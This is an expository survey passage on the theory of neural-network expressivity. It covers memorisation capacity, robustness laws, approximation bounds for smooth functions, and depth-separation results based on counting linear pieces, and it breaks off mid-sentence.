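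The later layers remove the digits from the front, r at a time. The first r digits of a number between 0 and 1 depend only on which of $2^r$ equal intervals it lies in, and a small group of neurons for each interval tests whether the number lies there. Multiplying the number by $2^r$ and subtracting the integer formed by those r digits leaves the remaining digits for the next round. At the end, the network picks out digit j with neurons that compute the AND of two bits as max(0, x + y − 1).

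The paper gives exact network sizes, which can be worked out for about a million labels. With n = 100,000 and m = 10, and all ten digits removed in one round, the network has 121,568 parameters and 7 hidden layers. That is about 30 times the proved minimum for ten hidden layers. If depth is not limited, taking n = 5,650 and m = 177 and removing one digit per round gives a network with 11,316 parameters but 887 hidden layers. Each of the 5,650 packed weights then needs 177 binary digits, and together they hold 1,000,050 bits, one for each label.

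Bartlett and colleagues prove that a ReLU network can extract the last digit of an $m$-bit number only if $m$ is at most of order $L\log(W/L)$, which their construction achieves. As the number increases in steps of its last digit, that digit alternates between 0 and 1, so the network's output must rise or fall $2^m - 1$ times. A ReLU network of limited size and depth has too few linear pieces to do this when $m$ is large.

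### Memorising any dataset

That construction uses points chosen for convenience. A VC dimension of N only means that the network can produce all labellings of *some* set of N points, which need not be the points in a given dataset.

A network with one hidden layer can fit yes/no labels on almost any set of points with about one parameter per label. Eric Baum showed in 1988 that N/d threshold neurons, rounded up, can fit any such labels on N points in d dimensions if the points are in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. Baum's construction passes a hyperplane through d points with label 1 and places the boundaries of two neurons just on either side of it, so that the pair picks out those points and no others. If more than half the labels are 1, the network picks out the points labelled 0 instead. For 50,000 points in 784 dimensions this takes 64 neurons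 and 50,305 parameters, compared with 39.3 million for Hornik and colleagues' construction. *Network size and weights size for memorization with two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Eldan and colleagues, 2020) shows that four times as many ReLU neurons can fit arbitrary real-valued labels.

Deep networks need far fewer parameters. *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) proves that about $\sqrt{N}$ parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to fit arbitrary labels on any N points that lie within a bounded region and at least some distance δ apart. The network is 12 neurons wide and very deep. It projects the points onto a line on which they stay apart, and divides the line into about $\sqrt{N\log N}$ intervals with $\sqrt{N/\log N}$ points each. For N = 1,000,000, that is about 4,464 intervals of 224 points. Each interval has two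 weights with many bits, one listing the positions of its points and the other listing their labels. The network finds the interval that contains the projected input, reads both lists by bit extraction, and returns the label whose position matches.

The label weight has 224 binary digits. The position weight is much longer. For points in a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions, with δ = 0.01, each position takes 56 digits and the whole list takes 12,544. The 4,464 label weights together hold a million bits, one per label, and storing the positions as well multiplies this total by a factor that grows only logarithmically with N and 1/δ.

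Using fewer parameters does not reduce the total memory, because each parameter then needs more bits. Vardi and colleagues prove that a network with $N^{1-\epsilon}$ parameters, for ε between 0 and ½, needs at least about $N^{\epsilon}$ bits in each, and that this is enough up to logarithmic factors. If weights have only b bits, the number of parameters must be about N/b. Giving weights more than about $\sqrt{N}$ bits does not reduce the number of parameters further, because the VC dimension of a ReLU network with W parameters is at most of order $W^2$. Boué's sine, by contrast, can extract any number of digits from a single weight. Vardi and colleagues left open whether ordinary training can find these ReLU networks.

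The requirement that points lie some distance apart is necessary. Eduardo Sontag proved in 1997 that a network with any of the standard activations needs at least (N − 1)/2 parameters to fit every labelling of every set of N points in general position. This is compatible with Vardi and colleagues' result because their network grows, though slowly, as the points get closer together, so no single size works for all distances.

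The labels must also come from a finite list. *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth* (2026) shows that if the labels can be any real numbers and the network must match them exactly, the number of parameters must be of order N, however far apart the data points are. This is because fitting N independent real labels takes N degrees of freedom, and W parameters provide only W.

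### Fitting labels smoothly

A network that memorises its data may give a different answer when an input moves slightly. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) asked how many parameters a ReLU network needs to give the right label everywhere within some distance of each data point. They write this distance as a fraction ρ of half the gap between the closest two points with different labels. About $\sqrt{N}$ parameters are still enough when ρ is at most $1/(5N\sqrt{d})$, which is one seven-millionth for 50,000 points in 784 dimensions. For larger ρ, some datasets require at least $\rho^2\min(N-1, d)$ neurons in the first hidden layer. With the same N and d, ρ = ½ gives 196 neurons and 153,860 parameters in that layer alone, whereas the first hidden layer of Vardi and colleagues' network has one neuron.

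Another way to measure smoothness is the Lipschitz constant Λ, the largest ratio between the change in a function's output and the distance its input moves. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a trade-off between Λ and the number of parameters. Let σ² be the noise level, meaning the average variance of the label when the input is known. With high probability over the data, every function f in a family with W parameters satisfies, up to logarithmic factors,

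$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 \le \sigma^2-\varepsilon \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Lambda \ge \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{Nd}{W}}.$$

A function whose error is below σ² has fitted some of the noise. Keeping Λ below a constant while fitting noise requires W to be of order Nd. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, Nd is 47 million, while 60,000 parameters would be enough to fit the labels if the function did not have to be smooth.

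The proof is a counting argument with probabilities. Suppose the labels are coin tosses, +1 or −1, and take one fixed function. If nothing is known about the function, the chance that it matches all N tosses is at most $2^{-N}$. But a smooth function of many variables is nearly constant on most inputs. Bubeck and Sellke assume this property, which they call isoperimetry, in the form

$$P\bigl(|f(x)-\text{mean}| \ge t\bigr) \le 2e^{-dt^2/(2c\Lambda^2)},$$

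where c is a constant that depends on how the inputs are distributed. The function therefore cannot be near +1 on a good share of the inputs and near −1 on another. One of the two sets has a probability of at most about $e^{-d/\Lambda^2}$, and the chance of fitting all N labels is about $e^{-Nd/\Lambda^2}$. Compared with $2^{-N}$, the exponent has gained a factor of d. If the weights are bounded, one can round them to a grid, which leaves about $e^W$ functions, ignoring logarithms. The chance that any of them fits is then at most $e^{W - Nd/\Lambda^2}$, which is negligible unless W is at least $Nd/\Lambda^2$.

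This many parameters are also enough. One can store all N inputs and their labels, which takes N(d + 1) numbers, and put a smooth bump of the right height at each input. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are so far apart that the bump at one input does not change the function's value at the others.

The law depends on noise in the labels, because a small and smooth function might match every label if the labels followed a rule exactly. Bubeck and Sellke tentatively treat the few per cent of images that good models get wrong as the noise in a real dataset. They also point out that the law does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

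The law also requires bounded weights, at least for networks with two hidden layers. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a network, with a very complicated activation, that violates the law with a single unbounded parameter. For one hidden layer, Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj conjectured that the law holds for weights of any size. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proves this up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and other piecewise linear activations, so a smooth fit needs about one neuron per data point. Each ReLU neuron makes a kink in the function along a hyperplane, and kinks on different hyperplanes cannot cancel. A function with Lipschitz constant Λ therefore has no kink sharper than 2Λ, which limits the number of distinguishable functions even when the weights are huge. The proof does not cover smooth activations, for which the conjecture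 is still open in general.

The factor of d depends mainly on the isoperimetry assumption, which holds for Gaussian data and for points spread evenly over a sphere or a cube. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves only that Λ is at least of order $\sqrt{N/W}$, which leaves open whether about N parameters are enough.

Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studied data with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as inputs whose coordinates follow a Laplace distribution. The original bound still holds for such data as long as a quantity Q, which is roughly W times a logarithm, is at most 61N. A network with Nd parameters far exceeds that limit when d is 784. Above the limit, Peter's bound on Λ is of order $\sqrt{d}\,N/(N+Q)$, which requires only about $N\sqrt{d}$ parameters for a smooth fit. For the 60,000 images, that is 1.7 million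 parameters, compared with 47 million under the original law. Peter also constructs an example in which the weaker bound is correct up to a constant, though only for Q above $2^{28}N$.

Real images occupy only a small part of the space of all pixel values, so it is unclear which d to use for them. Bubeck and Sellke call their comparison with experiments highly speculative. For MNIST, 60,000 images of handwritten digits, they take an effective dimension of 15 to 150, which gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In experiments by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, networks trained to resist small changes to the image went from about 10% to about 90% accuracy at roughly 200,000 parameters, and reached 95% at about 3 million.

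Bubeck and Sellke predicted that good robust models for ImageNet, which has 14 million photographs, would need $10^{10}$ to $10^{11}$ parameters, when robust models at the time had $10^8$ to $10^9$. The prediction assumes an effective dimension of roughly a thousand or more. They also cite a published estimate of about 40, which would give 560 million parameters, a size existing models had already reached. They consider it unclear how accurate such estimates of dimension are for this purpose, partly because data confined to a small region behave as if they had more dimensions.

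## Approximating smooth functions to a given accuracy

A network that replaces a slow physical simulation has to be nearly right at every input, whereas one that memorises a dataset has to be right only on a finite list. No ReLU network of fixed size can approximate every continuous function to a given accuracy, so the theorems limit how sharply the target function may vary. The usual class contains the functions on the cube $[0,1]^d$ whose values and partial derivatives up to order $s$ all lie between −1 and 1. The error ε is the largest gap between the network and the target on the cube.

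To estimate roughly how many numbers it takes to describe such a function, we can divide the cube into $N^d$ small cubes of side $1/N$ and replace the function in each one by a Taylor polynomial, which matches its value and its first $s-1$ derivatives at one point. The error is of order $N^{-s}$, so accuracy $\varepsilon$ requires $N$ of about $\varepsilon^{-1/s}$, which gives $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ small cubes with a few coefficients each. For 10 inputs, two derivatives and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is 10 cubes along each side and $10^{10}$ in all. (This figure and the later ones ignore constants.) In *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (2016), Dmitry Yarotsky turned this approximation into a ReLU network with $O(\varepsilon^{-d/s}\log(1/\varepsilon))$ weights and a depth of order $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

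### If the weights vary continuously with the target

DeVore, Howard and Micchelli (1989), in *Optimal nonlinear approximation*, proved that no cleverer design does much better if a small change in the target always leads to a small change in the weights. Under that condition

$$W \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s},$$

where c does not depend on ε. The theorem allows any rule for turning W numbers into a function, so the activation and the wiring make no difference.

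*Sharp Lower Bounds on the Manifold Widths of Sobolev and Besov Spaces* (Siegel, 2024) gives a short version of the proof. It divides the cube into at least W + 1 small cubes of side $1/m$ and puts a smooth bump in each of W + 1 of them. Shrinking a bump to fit a cube of that size multiplies its s-th derivatives by $m^s$, so for the bump to stay in the class, its height h can only be of order $m^{-s}$. The proof then takes all sums of these bumps with coefficients between −1 and 1, at least one of which is 1 or −1. Every such sum belongs to the class, and the possible lists of coefficients form the surface of a (W + 1)-dimensional cube, which is topologically a sphere.

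The Borsuk–Ulam theorem says that any continuous map from this surface to lists of W numbers sends some pair of opposite points to the same list. For W = 1, imagine walking along the outline of a square from one point to the opposite one. The weight at your position minus the weight at the point opposite you has changed sign by the end, so it was zero somewhere on the way.

Some target f and its negative −f therefore get the same weights, so the network gives the same output for both. At the peak of a full-height bump, one target equals h and the other −h, so the output differs from one of them by at least h. The error is therefore at least of order $m^{-s}$, or $W^{-s/d}$. Rearranging this gives the bound.

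The proof fails without continuity. Siegel points out that a single parameter is then enough, because a curve can pass arbitrarily close to every function in the class. Boué's one-parameter formula uses the same kind of trick.

### If the weights may jump

A ReLU network cannot trace such a curve, so a weaker bound survives. Yarotsky's 2016 paper derives it from the VC dimension. Place a bump at each of $N^d$ grid points and let its height be either 0 or h, with h of order $N^{-s}$. If a network can come within h/3 of every function of this kind, a threshold at h/2 turns its output into any yes/no labelling of the grid points one likes. Its VC dimension is then at least $N^d$, which is of order $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of order $W^2$,

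$$W \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2s)}.$$

In the example, this gives $10^5$ parameters instead of $10^{10}$.

Only extremely deep networks can get that low. Under the sharper limit of order $WL\log W$ on the VC dimension, a network with 100 hidden layers still needs about 4.5 million parameters, and one with $10^5$ parameters needs about 6,000 hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the number of parameters can hardly be reduced. Gühring and colleagues report a lower bound of order $\varepsilon^{-(d-1)/s}$ neurons for any continuous activation, which is a billion neurons and 12 billion parameters in the example.

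*The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) constructs networks that reach the bound for every degree of smoothness. *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2018) had already done so for functions with at most one derivative. In the example, the network groups the $10^{10}$ small cubes into $10^5$ blocks of $10^5$ cubes. Each block has one weight, whose digits store the Taylor coefficients for all its cubes. A few digits per cube are enough, because neighbouring cubes have similar coefficients and only the changes need storing. The network finds the block that contains the input, then uses bit extraction to read the digits cube by cube until it reaches the right one. This takes about $10^5$ layers. Bigger blocks would need fewer weights for storage, but they would need so many more layers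 that the total number of parameters would rise.

A plain fully connected network of width $2d+10$ does as well up to a logarithmic factor, but the constants matter here. At width 30, each layer has 930 parameters, so even one layer per cube in a block takes 93 million parameters rather than $10^5$.

The exponent $d/(2s)$ applies to ReLU and other piecewise-polynomial activations with finitely many pieces. For the standard sigmoid, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk can prove only $d/(4s)$, which gives about 300 parameters in the example, and they do not know whether sigmoid networks can use fewer parameters than the ReLU bound requires. If a network may also use a sine activation, on the order of $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$ weights are enough, and one of those weights encodes all the information about the target function.

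For ReLU networks and smooth targets, the lower bound also stays the same up to logarithms when a network is judged by its average error instead of its worst error. The VC argument does not apply to average error, because a network can be badly wrong near the grid points and still have a small average error. Achour, Foucault and colleagues (2022), in *A general approximation lower bound in L^p norm*, instead compare how many clearly different functions the target class and the network family contain.

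### What the smaller network gives up

As with memorisation, the smaller network uses fewer parameters but not fewer bits. The bumps of height 0 or h give $2^{N^d}$ clearly different targets, so any family of networks that can approximate every function in the class needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ bits, which is $10^{10}$ in the example. Spread over $10^5$ weights, that is an average of $10^5$ binary digits per weight, or 30,000 decimal digits. At 16 bits per weight, a network with fixed wiring needs at least 625 million parameters, however the weights are chosen. The result of Grohs and colleagues on random smooth functions implies that the hard targets are not rare.

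Encoding the target in the digits of the weights also makes the choice of weights unstable, because the digits have to jump as the target changes smoothly. *Neural Network Approximation* (2020), a survey, describes the extreme case of a one-parameter curve that fills the class. A tiny change in the parameter generally changes the output a great deal, so it is impossible to fit the parameter to a target. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk expect their own networks to be hard to train with gradient-based methods.

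There is a stronger reason to expect this for smooth activations. If training starts from fixed weights and takes a fixed number of gradient steps, each step depends continuously on the target, so the final weights do too, and the 1989 bound applies. With far fewer than $10^{10}$ parameters, training will therefore miss the required accuracy on some target in the class, however many steps are fixed in advance. The argument doesn't directly cover ReLU, whose gradient jumps, or training that stops once the error is small enough.

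In *Quantified advantage of discontinuous weight selection in approximations with deep neural networks*, Yarotsky (2017) objects to the assumption that the weights depend continuously on the target function, since this need not hold in applications. Yarotsky cites a proof by Kainen and colleagues that the best weights generally depend discontinuously on the function, even with one hidden layer.

One can drop it and ask for stability in the other direction, so that a small error in the weights does little damage to the output. This is the idea behind the Lipschitz widths that *A Closed-Form Formula for Consistent Lipschitz Regression on Metric Spaces* (2026) uses as its standard of optimality. Let the weights lie in a ball of radius 1, and let the output change by at most γ times the change in the weights. The network then has at most about $(3\gamma/\varepsilon)^W$ outputs that differ by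 more than ε, so

$$W\log_2(3\gamma/\varepsilon) \ge c\,\varepsilon^{-d/s}.$$

For γ = 1,000, that is about 550 million parameters in the example. So a network that tolerates small errors in its weights needs nearly as many parameters as the 1989 theorem requires, even if its weights can change discontinuously with the function being approximated.

### Escaping exponential growth in d

With s = 2 and ε = 0.01, every two extra inputs multiply the bound $\varepsilon^{-d/s}$ by 100. This exponential growth in d is called the curse of dimensionality. The 1989 bound holds for every method whose weights depend continuously on the target function, so such methods can avoid the curse only by approximating a smaller class of functions. The simplest way to shrink the class is to require more smoothness as d grows. If s = d/2, the bound is $\varepsilon^{-2}$ for any d.

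Andrew Barron's class uses the Fourier transform $\hat f(\xi)$, which measures how strongly a wave of frequency ξ contributes to f. The condition is

$$\int |\xi|\,|\hat f(\xi)|\,d\xi < \infty,$$

so fast waves may contribute only a little. Such a function is, up to a constant factor C, an average over infinitely many sigmoid neurons. If one picks N of them at random, their mean has a typical error of order $C/\sqrt N$, much as the error of an opinion poll depends on how many people it asks and not on the size of the country. So about $\varepsilon^{-2}$ neurons in one hidden layer are enough for a root-mean-square error of ε. Gühring and colleagues give the refined rate $\varepsilon^{-2d/(d+1)}$, which for d = 10 and ε = 0.01 is about 4,300 neurons, or 52,000 parameters. The rate hides C, which can itself grow with d.

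A closely related class consists of averages of ReLU neurons with bounded weights. According to Achour and colleagues, one-hidden-layer networks with W neurons and bounded weights approximate this class with an error of at least order $W^{-1/2-3/(2d)}$. In the example, this bound gives about 1,200 neurons.

Functions built by composition also avoid exponential growth in d. In $h_3(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4))$, for example, each h is a smooth function of only two variables, so a deep network can approximate each piece separately with order $\varepsilon^{-2/s}$ neurons. *The Representation Power of Neural Networks* (Blanchard and Bennouna, 2020) quotes a result of Mhaskar and colleagues that the total is of order $d\,\varepsilon^{-2/s}$ neurons. The example then takes 1,000 neurons. If the weights vary continuously with the function being approximated, the power of ε cannot improve, because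 the class includes every smooth function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ alone. The construction depends on knowing how the pieces fit together, which a person or the training has to find out.

Blanchard and Bennouna themselves study the Korobov class. Its functions are zero on the boundary of the cube, and they have bounded derivatives up to second order in each variable separately, including all the mixed ones. For d = 10 that includes a derivative of order 20. They prove a lower bound for continuous weights, and give a ReLU network with two hidden layers:

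$$\varepsilon^{-1/2}\Bigl(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Bigr)^{(d-1)/2} \;\lesssim\; W \;\lesssim\; \varepsilon^{-1/2}\Bigl(\ln\tfrac1\varepsilon\Bigr)^{3(d-1)/2}.$$

Here $W$ counts only the parameters whose values depend on the target, and $\lesssim$ ignores constants. The two bounds can fairly be called nearly matching as ε shrinks to zero. At d = 10 and ε = 0.01, however, the lower bound is about 9,700 and the upper bound about 9 billion, hardly fewer than the $10^{10}$ for functions with only two derivatives. The upper bound is this large because the power of the logarithm grows with d, and the logarithmic factor dominates at moderate accuracy.

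### Particular functions that defeat shallow networks

All these bounds are about the worst function in a class. A few theorems name the function, at the price of limiting the depth. Gonon, Graeber and Jentzen (2026), in *The necessity of depth for artificial neural networks*, consider the product $x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ and its sine, on a cube $[a,b]^d$ that extends beyond 1 or −1. They measure the largest error anywhere in the cube. For any fixed error below 1, a ReLU network with L hidden layers needs at least

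$$(1+1/c)^{d/(L+1)}$$

parameters, even if its weights can be arbitrarily large. If the depth may grow to the order of $d^2/\varepsilon$, the order of $d^3/\varepsilon$ parameters is enough for the product and $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ for its sine, with no weight above 1 in size.

On $[0,2]^{10}$ the product runs from 0 to 1,024 along the diagonal, so its sine goes through about 163 waves, and each additional input doubles that number. A shallow ReLU network needs very many neurons to oscillate that often. The difficulty depends heavily on the size of the cube. On $[0,1]^d$ the product never exceeds 1 and is tiny over most of the cube. Blanchard and Bennouna approximate it there with two hidden layers and a number of neurons that grows only polynomially.

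Gonon and colleagues also construct smooth functions, bounded by 1, for which the constant is explicit and the lower bound is $2^{d/(L+1)}$ parameters. With 100 inputs and one hidden layer, that is about $10^{15}$. With nine hidden layers it is 1,024, and a fully connected network with 12 neurons in its first layer already has more parameters than that.

Grohs, Ibragimov and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result for root-mean-square error with normally distributed inputs in *Lower bounds for artificial neural network approximations*. For a specific sequence of functions and any δ between 0 and 1, ReLU networks with at most order $d^{1-\delta}$ hidden layers need a number of parameters exponential in $d^\delta$. With about $d$ hidden layers, order $d^3$ parameters are enough. Unlike the result for products, this one assumes the weights grow at most polynomially with $d$.

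### Whether images and text are smooth in these senses

Gonon and colleagues motivate their work with a network that takes a grey-scale image of 100 by 100 pixels, and so has 10,000 inputs, and estimates the probability that the image shows a car. If we knew only that this function has two bounded derivatives, the 1989 bound for an error of 0.1 would be $10^{5000}$ parameters, yet networks that recognise cars have millions or billions. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which covers the worst function in the class and errors on every possible image, most of which look like noise. But having two bounded derivatives is plainly a poor description of the task.

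It is much less clear which description fits real tasks. These papers prove theorems about their classes of functions but do not test whether real tasks belong to them. Barron's condition would be hard to test, because the integral depends on the function over the whole cube, and photographs occupy only a tiny part of it. The Korobov condition, at least as Blanchard and Bennouna state it, fails for recognizing cars. It requires the function to be zero on the boundary of the cube, which includes every image with a completely black pixel, so the function could not label any such image a car. Composition seems to suit pictures, because their objects have parts made of smaller parts, but nobody in this literature has written down the simpler functions that would make up a car recognizer.

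The bound may depend only on the effective dimension of the data, and Bubeck and Sellke cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet. Even then, for functions with two bounded derivatives and an error of 0.01, the bound is $10^{40}$ parameters. Lowering it to a billion would require about nine bounded derivatives.

The smoothness assumptions cannot be applied directly to text, because words come from a finite list and a function of text has no derivatives until a model assigns each word a vector. The function's smoothness then depends on the values the model gives between those vectors, where there is no text to check them against.

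## Counting linear pieces to measure what extra layers save

Most of the bounds so far concern the worst function in a class. For ReLU networks, we can also get a bound for a particular function if its graph has many kinks. We count the straight pieces of the graph and compare the total with the largest number of pieces a network of a given size can produce.

Take a network with a single input $x$. Each neuron in the first hidden layer computes a weighted sum, which is a straight line in $x$, and outputs zero wherever that line is negative. Its output therefore has a kink where the line crosses zero, and a line that isn't flat crosses zero exactly once. So $w$ neurons make at most $w$ kinks, which cut the $x$-axis into at most $w+1$ intervals. Inside each interval every output is straight, so the second layer's weighted sums are straight there too, and each of its neurons can again add at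 most one kink per interval. Each hidden layer thus multiplies the number of pieces by at most $w+1$. The output layer only adds straight lines together and makes no kinks, so a network with $L$ hidden layers of width $w$ has at most

$$(w+1)^L$$

pieces. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity Saturation*, prove the same bound for networks with many inputs, as long as one counts the pieces along a straight line through the input space. If the layers have different widths, the bound is the product of the widths, each increased by one.

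Widening a layer adds more functions together, while adding a layer composes functions, which can produce more linear pieces. Matus Telgarsky states in *Representation Benefits of Deep Feedforward Networks* (2015) that the sum of two functions with $k$ and $l$ linear pieces has at most $k+l$ pieces, while feeding one function into the other can give $kl$.

### A sawtooth from forty neurons

Telgarsky's example starts from the tent map, which takes two ReLU neurons:

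$$T(x) = 2\max(0,x) - 4\max(0,x-\tfrac12).$$

The tent function $T(x)$ rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from ½ to 1. Suppose a second copy takes $T(x)$ as its input. While $x$ goes from 0 to ½, $T(x)$ covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the second copy produces a complete tent. While $x$ goes from ½ to 1, $T(x)$ covers the same range backwards, so the second copy produces another. $T(T(x))$ therefore has two tents and four linear pieces, and each further copy doubles both numbers. A network of $k$ copies has $k$ hidden layers and $2k$ neurons, and the function it computes has $2^k$ linear pieces.

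For $k = 20$ that is 40 neurons and 1,048,576 pieces. A network with one hidden layer has at most $w+1$ pieces, so it needs at least 1,048,575 neurons to match this. With four hidden layers, $(w+1)^4$ must be at least $2^{20}$, so the width must be at least 31. These bounds are almost exact. A layer of 32 neurons can draw a sawtooth with 32 pieces, and four such layers in a row produce $32^4 = 2^{20}$. The same recipe works for other depths:

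| Hidden layers | Width needed, at least | Width that works | Parameters at that width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 3,145,729 |
| 2 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 1,052,673 |
| 4 | 31 | 32 | 3,265 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 193 |
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 121 |

Allowing some error hardly helps the shallow networks. At the multiples of $1/2^{20}$ the sawtooth is alternately 0 and 1, so the output of a network with error below ½ everywhere must cross ½ between each multiple and the next, 1,048,576 times in all. Each straight piece can cross ½ only once, so the network needs at least that many pieces. If an error of ½ is allowed, the constant ½ is good enough, as it was for XOR. Allowing the network to be wrong at some of the points doesn't help much either. Telgarsky proved that a function with $t$ pieces, used to label $n$ such points as 0 or 1, mislabels at least a fraction $(n-4t)/(3n)$ of them. A network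 with one hidden layer of 100,000 neurons therefore mislabels at least a fifth of the million points.

The general theorem came a year later, in Telgarsky's *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (2016). A ReLU network with at most $k$ layers and $2^k$ neurons can have only about $2^{k^2}$ pieces, too few to match the teeth of a tent function composed with itself slightly more than $k^2$ times. In the version in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the deep network has on the order of $k^2$ layers and $k^2$ neurons, and every network within the shallow limits has an error of at least a fixed share of the area under the teeth. The original lower bound is broader and also holds for certain convolutional networks and for boosted decision trees, according to *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026).

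### What a million pieces are good for

The teeth of the sawtooth are all identical. A network with 121 parameters cannot set the heights of a million kinks independently, so a network with a huge number of pieces can still represent only a narrow range of functions. Milkert, Hyde and Laine (2023), in *Compelling ReLU Networks to Exhibit Exponentially Many Linear Regions at Initialization*, remark that such waves are not much use on their own.

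They become useful when a network adds them up. The sum

$$x - \frac{T(x)}{4} - \frac{T(T(x))}{16} - \frac{T(T(T(x)))}{64} - \dots$$

converges to $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, and Yarotsky's networks for smooth functions rest on it. After $m$ tents the error is at most $1/4^{m+1}$. An error of one in a million takes nine hidden layers and 26 neurons, two for the tent in each layer and one in every layer after the first to carry the running total. With one hidden layer the piece count gives a bound for this task as well. The best straight line over an interval of length $h$ misses $x^2$ by $h^2/8$, so the error stays below one in a million only with at least 354 pieces, or 353 neurons. For the error of 0.01 that the first section's table mentioned, four pieces are enough and depth is of no use.

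The saving also depends on how one measures a network's size. The twenty-fold sawtooth has a slope of about a million along each tooth, so a change of one millionth in the input can take the output from 0 to 1. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) measures a network by a norm that grows with the size of its weights, and under that measure the sawtooth's advantage from depth disappears. If one keeps the norm small by scaling the tent down until its peak is below ½, composing it with itself shrinks the function and adds no teeth.

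A function with few linear pieces can still be hard to represent. The maximum of $n$ numbers has at most $n$ pieces along any line, so counting pieces gives a lower bound of only $n-1$ neurons for a network with one hidden layer. But for $n = 3$, no network with one hidden layer computes the maximum, however wide it is.

### Networks in practice have far fewer pieces

The bound $(w+1)^L$ is a maximum over all settings of the weights, and ordinary settings give far fewer pieces. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) proved in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* that in a network with random weights, the average number of pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of neurons, whatever the depth. Each neuron's weighted sum crosses zero only a few times on a typical line, so each neuron adds a roughly constant number of kinks, and the number of pieces does not multiply from layer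 to layer.

Hanin and Rolnick then trained several networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and counted the exact number of linear pieces along a line. The count started close to the number of neurons, dipped a little early in training, recovered, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value for 20 passes through the data. A network with three hidden layers of 64 neurons has only 192 neurons, but could in principle have $65^3 = 274{,}625$ pieces along a line. They also found that adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the sawtooth network's weights destroyed most of the teeth.

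For networks with one input, Kogan, Jananthan and Kepner (2025) showed in *Complexity of One-Dimensional ReLU DNNs* that the expected number of pieces divided by the number of neurons tends to 1 as the layers get wider. Each first-layer neuron makes one kink, and a deeper neuron's weighted sum crosses zero once on average over the whole line, whatever its depth. In very wide layers, almost all of these kinks remain in the output.

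Trained networks were also much larger than the lower bound requires. Qi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on one-input functions with a known number of pieces, and looked for the smallest network that came within 0.02 of the target everywhere. For targets with 4, 8, 12 and 16 pieces, the theoretical minimum is 2 to 5 neurons, but the smallest successful networks had 108 to 150. For 24 and 32 pieces, no network with up to 192 neurons succeeded. The bound still holds, but it was too low by a factor of about 30 or more for the networks that succeeded.

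They also trained a network with three layers of 32 neurons on random points in a square, with random labels, and counted its pieces over the square. Before training there were about 1,150. Training on 500 points raised the number to about 4,200. With 10,000 points, a harder task, it fell to around 40, and the network failed to separate the labels. So a network may use fewer pieces on a harder task, and you cannot judge a task's difficulty by counting the trained network's pieces. *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry* (2026) reports a related effect in networks with one hidden layer, where after training the data can occupy far fewer on/off patterns of the neurons than there are neurons.

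Milkert and colleagues wrote the weights of a small network in terms of the positions of the tents' peaks, so that five hidden layers of four neurons always had $2^5 = 32$ pieces during the first phase of training. On four smooth curves, such as $x^3$ and a quarter of a sine wave, the best of 30 runs had a mean squared error between 25 and 900 times smaller than the best run with ordinary random starting weights. They also used the same construction in the final layers of an image classifier and retrained those layers on ImageNet. The classifier learned faster at first but finished at about the same accuracy. Extra pieces seem to help a network fit a curve precisely, but perhaps don't help much with classifying images.

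### One hidden layer against two

Telgarsky's deep networks get deeper as the function gets harder. Counting pieces along a line can't show that adding one layer to a network of fixed depth saves exponentially many neurons. A network with two hidden layers of width $w$ has at most $(w+1)^2$ pieces, and a single hidden layer with $w^2+2w$ neurons can have as many, so this method can prove at most a quadratic saving.

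Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found another method in 2016, for functions of $d$ inputs. Their function is approximately radial, meaning that it depends almost entirely on the distance from the origin, and it oscillates as that distance grows. A network with two hidden layers needs few neurons to represent such a function. The first layer computes the sum of the squares $x_i^2$, each a function of one input, and the second applies a one-input function to the sum. In a network with a single hidden layer, each neuron's output varies in only one direction. Its Fourier transform therefore occupies a thin tube along that direction, while the transform of the radial function spreads over all directions. In high dimensions, covering a good share of those directions takes exponentially many tubes, and therefore exponentially many neurons.

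Their theorem puts no limit on the shallow network's weights, but it uses a heavy-tailed input distribution, which produces very distant points fairly often. Much of the later work, reviewed in Safran's *Every Layer Counts* (2026), tried to use more ordinary input distributions. Amit Daniely (2017) and others succeeded only by capping the shallow network's weights at an exponential size. The choice of distribution matters a great deal. Daniel Hsu and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the inputs are spread evenly over the cube $[-1,1]^d$, one hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed average accuracy.

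All of these exponential bounds were for networks with one hidden layer. For ten years, nobody could prove an exponential bound for networks with two or more hidden layers compared with networks that had any fixed larger number.

### Every additional layer

Safran's August 2026 paper closes that gap for every depth at once. For each $L \ge 1$ it gives a function of $d$ inputs, with values between 0 and 1, that a ReLU network with $L+1$ hidden layers of width at most $Cd^4$ computes exactly, where $C$ is a constant. Any network with $L$ hidden layers and width at most

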